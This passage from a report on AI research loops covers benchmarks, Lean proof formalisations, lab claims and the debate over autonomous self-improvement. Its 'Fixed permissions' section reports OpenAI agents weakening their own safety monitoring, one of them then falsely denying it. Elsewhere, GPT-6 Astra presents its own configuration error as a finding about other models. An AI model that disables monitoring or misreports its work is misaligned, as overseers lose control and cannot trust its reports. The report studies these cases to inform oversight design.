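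None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published techniques. backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* summarizes a worse result from another benchmark, in which Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3 percent of the progress people had made over several months. The two percentages use different tasks and measures, so the gap between them does not show how fast agents are improving. In Prime Intellect's table, though, the choice of model alone changes the result about tenfold.

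### Aiden in a public contest

Weco, the company behind AIDE², entered an agent called Aiden in Parameter Golf, an OpenAI recruiting contest. Entrants had to train the best language model they could under tight limits on size and computation. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026), based on a talk by Weco's Zhengyao Jiang, reports about 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Reviewers accepted 47 submissions as leaderboard records, including seven from Aiden.

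According to PulseAugur's *AI agent tops OpenAI hiring competition with autonomous research*, Aiden ran for 22 days, averaged about one record every three days, and set more records than any human participant. Because the records were reviewed, they are better evidence than a score Weco had measured itself, but counting records favors an entrant that works around the clock.

Aiden adopted ideas from human entrants, who in turn built on its programs. The seven records are therefore stronger evidence of what an agent can contribute to an active community of researchers than of what it could find alone. Prime Intellect's agents, which had no access to other people's entries, mostly stayed well short of the human record.

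### Mathematical proofs

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, automatically checks every step of a proof. A loop can therefore use Lean to score each attempt. Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error, which the agent uses to revise it. A correct proof passes every time, so the loop doesn't have to allow for attempts that score well by luck. Later proofs can also use any statement Lean has accepted, so many agents can work on different parts of a long proof at the same time.

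The projects in this section translated known proofs into Lean, whereas AlphaEvolve searches for new constructions. Translation is still difficult because published proofs skip steps that seem obvious to experts and rely on decades of earlier work that may not exist in Lean.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in 129 pages. Mathematicians expected a full translation into Lean to take years. Dozens of Claude agents completed one in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The run lasted from August 7 to 17, according to Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,300 statements, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

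The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that project director Tianyi Peng had developed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me stores a graph that links every statement to the smaller statements it depends on. If the main theorem follows from statements A and B, and A follows from C, different agents can work on B and C at once, and each can see from the graph what is still missing. An agent that joins later does not have to reconstruct the plan from old conversations.

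Peng gave the agents only occasional short mathematical instructions, such as to prioritize one theorem. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Lean's standard mathematical library, so the agents had proved the intended theorem.

Anthropic then tested how much of this support the agents needed. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher giving directions. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database, and a grader checked every proof they submitted.

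| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | Database and a lead agent |

The second run is not a fair measure of how quickly agents could translate a new proof. Anthropic gave the team the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones to prove, along with the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results that the first run had proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of the work. Martin calls the second run a "toy experiment", but it does show that general-purpose tools are enough to coordinate a very large team once someone has divided up the problem.

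On a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart for lack of memory, disk space or processing power, so Anthropic gave each of the 1,000 agents a separate virtual machine. A classifier checked every command before it ran, and the agents had no internet access. The second run's output would cost about $80,000 at the price of $40 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), not counting the text the agents read.

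Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to translate the same proof, calls the result extraordinary. He adds in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, since the theorem was already proved. The result matters because it shows what computers can now check.

### When the published proof is wrong

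A larger project required more help from people. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom, presents the first complete version in Lean. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines.

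The agents began with a written plan. Axiom's system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 31 contributors.

The translation exposed many mistakes in the published articles. Most were trivial, such as typos, but 34 were serious enough that Axiom had to depart notably from the published argument. The most important concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, a 1986 proof by Walter relied on a false claim, to which the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to close the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work.

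Lean could show that the published argument failed, but not which other argument would work. Specialists and agents had to find a new one together, so the project was more than a translation into Lean. It also shows that a loop can lack a useful next plan even when its evaluator is perfect.

A team led from Tsinghua University had been working toward the same goal with a system called FormaTheoria. It finds the relevant articles itself, translates them and builds the proofs. 韩 (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* (*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*) that the system records failed approaches so that agents do not repeat them. When a step looks doubtful, the system pauses and hands the decision to a person. Between January and August 2026, FormaTheoria proved four major theorems from the classification in more than 994,000 lines. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster.

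One of these four is the Feit–Thompson theorem, which 15 people had earlier spent six years translating. In early September, a member of the Tsinghua team still thought a complete check of the classification was a very long way off, but Axiom published one on October 26.

### Software and hardware

Loops work well for translating an existing program into another programming language. The old program usually comes with tests, and the scaffold can also check the new version by running both programs on the same input and comparing the outputs. The agent translates one part at a time, and each cycle takes as long as the tests do, from seconds to perhaps an hour.

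The comparison with the old program also helps close the gap between results on visible and hidden tests that SpecBench revealed. Engineers can generate as many new inputs as they like and get the expected output for each from the old program, a reference they lack when a program is written from scratch.

Anthropic states that, before their release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations." This is the company's claim about its own products, and it does not specify how much of the work ran as a loop and how much consisted of engineers giving one instruction after another.

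Measured results from companies tend to come from narrower problems, such as AMD's serving software and the tax-return drafts described earlier. Similar loops are beginning to reach hardware. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, reports that a system called JARVIS completed the whole cycle for a 60-hertz filter by itself. The filter's first version reduced the signal by 50.6 decibels, a factor of about 340 in amplitude. A filter is a convenient test case because an instrument can measure the result directly. The survey also cites OpenAI's statement that AI improved the combined power use, speed and area of chip designs by up to about 14 percent, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

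### AI laboratories

The leading laboratories have the strongest reason to use these loops, because a faster way to train models could help them build their next model. They mostly report publicly on how much work AI does, and only some of that work takes place in a closed loop.

Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports, citing Anthropic's June 2026 essay "When AI Builds Itself," that Claude had generated more than 80 percent of Anthropic's codebase and could make training code about 52 times faster. The codebase figure measures coding help, while the speedup is closer to a self-improvement loop because a program can time each version of the code.

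A 52-fold speedup of one program does not make research 52 times faster. If that program accounts for a share p of the time a project takes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/52)

When the training code takes up a fifth of the project, the factor is only 1.24. Such gains also depend on how inefficient the original code was. Recursive improved the NanoGPT speedrun record by less than 3 percent, because competitors had already removed most of the waste.

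The labs' formal tests of AI research are also fairly small. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic's internal evaluation involves optimizing a model on CPUs alone. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that used one GPU for less than a day. Success on such tasks is a sign of useful skills, but it is not the same as improving the training of a leading system.

According to 虎嗅网, AI writes over 75 percent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 percent of pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the shared code) involve little human interaction. Although the first percentage counts lines or files and the second counts pull requests, people evidently remain closely involved in most changes, including many that AI wrote.

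Anthropic has also measured a loop on a real research problem. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that work on weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model with answers from a weaker one, when the weaker one makes mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

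PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

The "best possible student" is the strong model trained on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible student is right 80 percent of the time. A student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on held-out data, which the agents beat. This is stronger evidence than the share of code written by AI, because it compares agents with people on the same measured problem. But two people spending a week on known methods is a modest standard, and Anthropic points out that most alignment research has no outcome that a program can grade.

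### The conditions for success

The clearest successes had a fast, automatic evaluator. A speedrun takes just over a minute, a nanochat experiment takes five minutes, and Lean checks each part of a long proof separately. Where scores were noisy, Recursive and Prime Intellect averaged several runs before accepting an improvement. They also kept the agents from passing the test by exploiting it.

People had usually narrowed the problem before the loop began. The speedruns came with a working program and a precise target. The second Fermat run started with 59 milestones, and Axiom's agents started with a plan of the whole classification. These projects could also save partial progress, such as a faster training program or a proved statement, so a failed attempt wasted only the time spent on it.

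Designing the training method for a company's next large model lacks most of these advantages. A full training run takes too long and costs too much for an agent to repeat hundreds of times. The agent can test its ideas on small models instead, but a gain there may disappear at full size. Karpathy's 20 improvements did carry over to a larger model, though that model was still small by industry standards, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that speedrun methods scale. Someone also has to decide which abilities the new model should have, and that decision can't be reduced to a single score. Owen (2026) takes up the wider question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, by the research group Epoch AI.

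## What people still decide

InnovationEval tests whether agents can discover a training method as good as one that people recently found. In the first version, which Owen describes, the human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced this method. They used thousands of dollars of GPU time on experiments, but their best result achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. This version covers only one method, so a broader test could give a different result.

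The agents fell this far short even though people had already chosen the problem and the standard of success. People still make choices like these for almost every loop, and the table gives the main reason. "Ability" means agents make the decision badly, "cost" means enough trials would be too expensive, and "restriction" means people prefer to keep the decision even where an agent could make it.

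| Decision | How people make it | Main obstacle to leaving it to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | They write the instructions or pick a benchmark | Ability: agents are better at planning a study than at choosing its question |
| Evaluator | They write the scoring code and lock it | Restriction: an agent that controls its score can raise it without doing better work |
| Budget | They set a limit in hours, runs or dollars | Cost: long training runs are so expensive that someone has to ration them |
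| What may be edited | They list the files and systems the agent can change | Restriction: agents sometimes misread what they are allowed to do |
| When to stop | They set a limit or watch the run | Ability: agents may give up early or keep testing after useful progress has ended |
| Whether a result matters | They read it and decide what to use | Ability: agents struggle to tell a key finding from a minor one or an error |

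The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its own evaluators, but people still supply the anchor used to determine which evaluators to trust.

### Work without an automatic score

Epoch AI also tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders checked each result by hand against the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand over the task.

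*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 percent. They may have met the easier requirements first, so this score doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to automation. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

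*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round from November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index was a poor guide to their performance on this work. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

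In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If an agent with this preference also judges the results, it may reject a person's correction and keep its own weaker version. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias when models predicted the outcomes of experiments, so the bias may mainly affect work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

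In a longer test, Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton University gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do its own research and write a paper. The original researchers gave its work 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other, 虎嗅网 reports in an article from Nature Portfolio.

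The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and did not reward-hack. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and did not backtrack when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing credit unused. Some researchers think a stricter scaffold would solve part of the problem, and Kapoor's team is still improving the one it used.

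In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favored ideas resembling their own, so they may have been harsh judges. But automatic judges would be a poor replacement, because they agreed only weakly with the scientists. Evans also found that no model proposed a null hypothesis, which states that an effect does not exist, without being prompted, while people did so more freely. An agent that never considers this possibility could spend a whole run trying to strengthen an effect that isn't there.

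*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models' proposals with published work by a leading political scientist, and separates the choice of a question from the design of a study. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Many human researchers would also fail to meet that standard.

### A good score on the wrong problem

A loop can work exactly as intended and still produce something useless, because the people who set it up gave it the wrong problem. Suppose a city wants to know how many bicycles to put at each hire station. It gives an agent the record of past hires and a score for predicting them. A station cannot hire out more bicycles than it has, so the record contains

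hires = min(demand, bicycles available)

If 30 people want a bicycle at a station with 10, the record shows 10 rentals. A program that predicts 10 gets a perfect score, while one that predicts 30, the number the city needs, has an error of 20. As the forecast improves by this measure, it gets better at predicting how many bicycles were available at the busiest stations, so a city that follows it will keep sending those stations too few.

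The usual protections for a score don't help here. The hidden test data come from the same record, and repeating a run only reduces noise. This isn't reward hacking either, since the agent does what the city asked. If the agent proposes a plan that corrects for empty stations, the plan scores worse and a keep-or-revert rule discards it.

Finding the mistake requires information from outside the score, such as a record of when each station was empty. Someone then has to change the evaluator, which most loops don't let the agent do. This rule prevents cheating, but it also prevents the agent from fixing a badly framed problem. One compromise is to let the agent stop and report a suspected flaw, but leave the change to a person.

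Agents don't always recognize such flaws, even when they caused them. In one of the Epoch tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. Hong and colleagues found that it had set the token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. With that many answers missing, a model that gets 80 percent of its completed answers right would seem to score only 62 percent (0.78 × 80). A loop that built on this finding would try to fix a weakness the models might not have.

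### Agents that plan their own learning

An agent that could assess its own learning might notice sooner that its loop was on the wrong track. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents need this ability to keep improving across different kinds of tasks. They call it intrinsic metacognitive learning and divide it into three parts. A bicycle-forecasting agent might use them as follows:

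- **Knowledge** of its abilities, the task and the ways it could learn: it predicts working days well but holidays badly.
- **Planning** what to learn and how: it spends its next ten runs on holidays and looks for data on public events.
- **Evaluation** of the learning itself: it checks whether those ten runs helped more than ten runs of ordinary tuning.

In most current systems, people choose the tasks, the learning method and the measure of success in advance. Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why this fixed routine eventually stops working. The agent may meet tasks that the routine does not suit. For instance, a loop that trains on correct answers cannot teach a skill for which nobody has an answer key. The agent may also outgrow the routine. If its ability to write solutions improves faster than its ability to check them, more of its mistakes will pass its own checks.

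STaR trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a correct answer. People decided almost every part of that process in advance. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has more control. It keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task, and it did better than agents that followed a curriculum designed by an expert. However, Voyager always learns new skills in the same way and never tests whether another way would work better.

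The Voyager comparison is good evidence for letting an agent choose its own tasks in a game, where progress is easy to see, but weaker evidence for doing so in research, where an agent can work for days without knowing whether it has made progress. Current models may also lack the necessary ability to learn from experience. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little sign that models do this when they play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly.

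Some agents already do part of what Liu and van der Schaar describe. In Prime Intellect's test, agents measured the noise in their own experiments, and the stronger ones retried failed ideas after the program changed. But an agent that evaluates its own learning can judge itself too leniently, as Kapoor's did. Liu and van der Schaar accept that people should keep part of the responsibility, and they call for oversight that develops with the agents' abilities.

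### Why long runs allow few rounds

Even an agent with excellent judgment needs results to learn from. If each plan depends on the previous result, then

number of rounds = time available / time per round

An agent can run about 100 rounds in a night if each experiment takes five minutes. If each training run takes two months, the agent can complete only six rounds in a year, however good it is. Running several plans at once produces more results per round but doesn't add rounds, and every plan needs its own hardware.

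Faster planning helps little when the experiments are slow. If people take a week to plan an experiment and three weeks to run it, an agent that plans it in an hour speeds up the work by only a third.

Money also limits the number of trials. Karpathy's agent ran 700 small experiments in two days. If it had run 700 full training runs at $100 million each, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have cost $70 billion. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so $70 billion is about 21 months of spending at that rate.

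In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also writes that better algorithms, rather than larger training runs, have driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated such figures.

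These statements are consistent, because researchers need compute to find out which algorithms are better. If a strong model takes less compute to train than outsiders assumed, a laboratory can run more full-size trials. But an agent in a self-improvement loop that has thousands of good ideas will still have to wait for compute to test them.

Loops might eventually reduce these costs. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a Chinese paper on whether self-improvement could curb the rising cost of developing advanced models. A more efficient training method would save compute in every later run, but the loop must first use compute to find it.

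### Fixed permissions

People have good reasons not to let an agent change its own evaluator, budget or monitoring software. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and one later falsely denied removing them. OpenAI said the behavior could be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

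A written rule against changing the monitoring might not have prevented this, because an agent still has to weigh such a rule against its other instructions. With a fixed permission, the computer system refuses the change however the agent interprets its instructions, and a person has to approve any exception. The false denial is also a reason to keep logs that the agent cannot edit, instead of asking it afterward what it did.

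Loops make fixed permissions more important because they give a rare mistake many chances to happen. If an agent misreads its limits in one attempt out of 1,000, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 700 attempts is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50 percent

The loop may preserve a mistake, such as removing a program's monitoring. If the program runs slightly faster without it, a rule that keeps every faster version will keep the change as an improvement.

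Fixed permissions also have drawbacks. They block some useful changes, and each request for an exception takes up someone's time. They protect only the systems that someone thought to include.

Other proposed restrictions apply to whole laboratories. Kaplan writes that they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because it is uncertain how well they can align AI systems with human intentions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

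Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that laboratories could easily game this one, for example by holding the loss steady while making the model more capable through reinforcement learning. The limit would then have the same weakness as a badly chosen evaluator in a loop.

### The dispute over full autonomy

OpenAI has given the clearest date. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic has not said how close it is to full autonomy, but reports that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research and development. Elon Musk said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in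 improving the Grok models of his company xAI.

By "leads", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, so its figure does not mean that a quarter of its research runs without people. That level of autonomy closely matches level 4 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates more than 60 AI research tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. People still correct the AI's course and approve its output at level 4, and only level 5 requires little or no human involvement.

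Those who expect full autonomy soon can point to how quickly models have taken over tasks that used to need people. Epoch removed a chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The best average in that study then rose from 65 to 82 percent within a month, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. AI may also be getting better quickly at choosing experiments. Hall and Myers cite an analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

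Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, considers the whole effort extremely dangerous. He expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research, because AI works much faster than people.

One reply is that a few remaining weaknesses can hold up an entire project. Suppose a project requires ten correct decisions and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will finish without help only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it gets each decision right 99 percent of the time, it will finish without help about 90 percent of the time. So an agent can do well on separate tasks and still need constant supervision, and a fairly small improvement can remove much of that need.

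Others expect diminishing returns. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to help build the next. He said attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The declining gains in the AutoSOTA logs fit this view, since easy improvements tend to come first.

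The disagreement depends on whether the system becomes better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Suppose one round raises a system's score by 10 points. The new system is 1.2 times as good at finding improvements, but the next ones are 1.5 times as hard to find. The next round then adds

10 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 8 points

If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds 0.8 times as much as the one before, the total gain cannot exceed 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. If the ratio were above 1, each round would add more than the last. Nobody has measured this ratio for a whole laboratory. The ignition test was meant to detect such an effect in a single research agent, but its results were too noisy to be conclusive.

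Declining gains within one run are weak evidence that the ratio is below 1, because the same language model usually proposes all the changes. A better model might find improvements that the old one missed. Aguirre also thinks that AI companies are now much closer to big leaps than the earlier experiments were.

A different argument is that loops will always need outside judgment, however capable the agents become. In the bicycle example, an agent could predict recorded hires perfectly and still not learn that the city cared about unmet demand. Someone has to tell the agent what the forecast is for, or at least give it evidence of what people want.

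The reply is that models can learn much of this from a limited number of human judgments. Evans trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. It did up to 27 percent better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. With such a model, people might need to assess only a sample of an agent's ideas. But the model also learns the scientists' biases, including their preference for ideas like their own and for probable ideas over novel ones. People would still have to check whether the research it rated highly turned out to be useful.

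The laboratories' dates do not resolve this dispute, partly because companies define recursive self-improvement differently. According to ABC News, some count any AI feedback on how to improve a model, while others require full autonomy. OpenAI could therefore have an automated researcher in 2028 while people still choose its goals and approve its results. OpenAI has also said that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily a goal, and that any decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.
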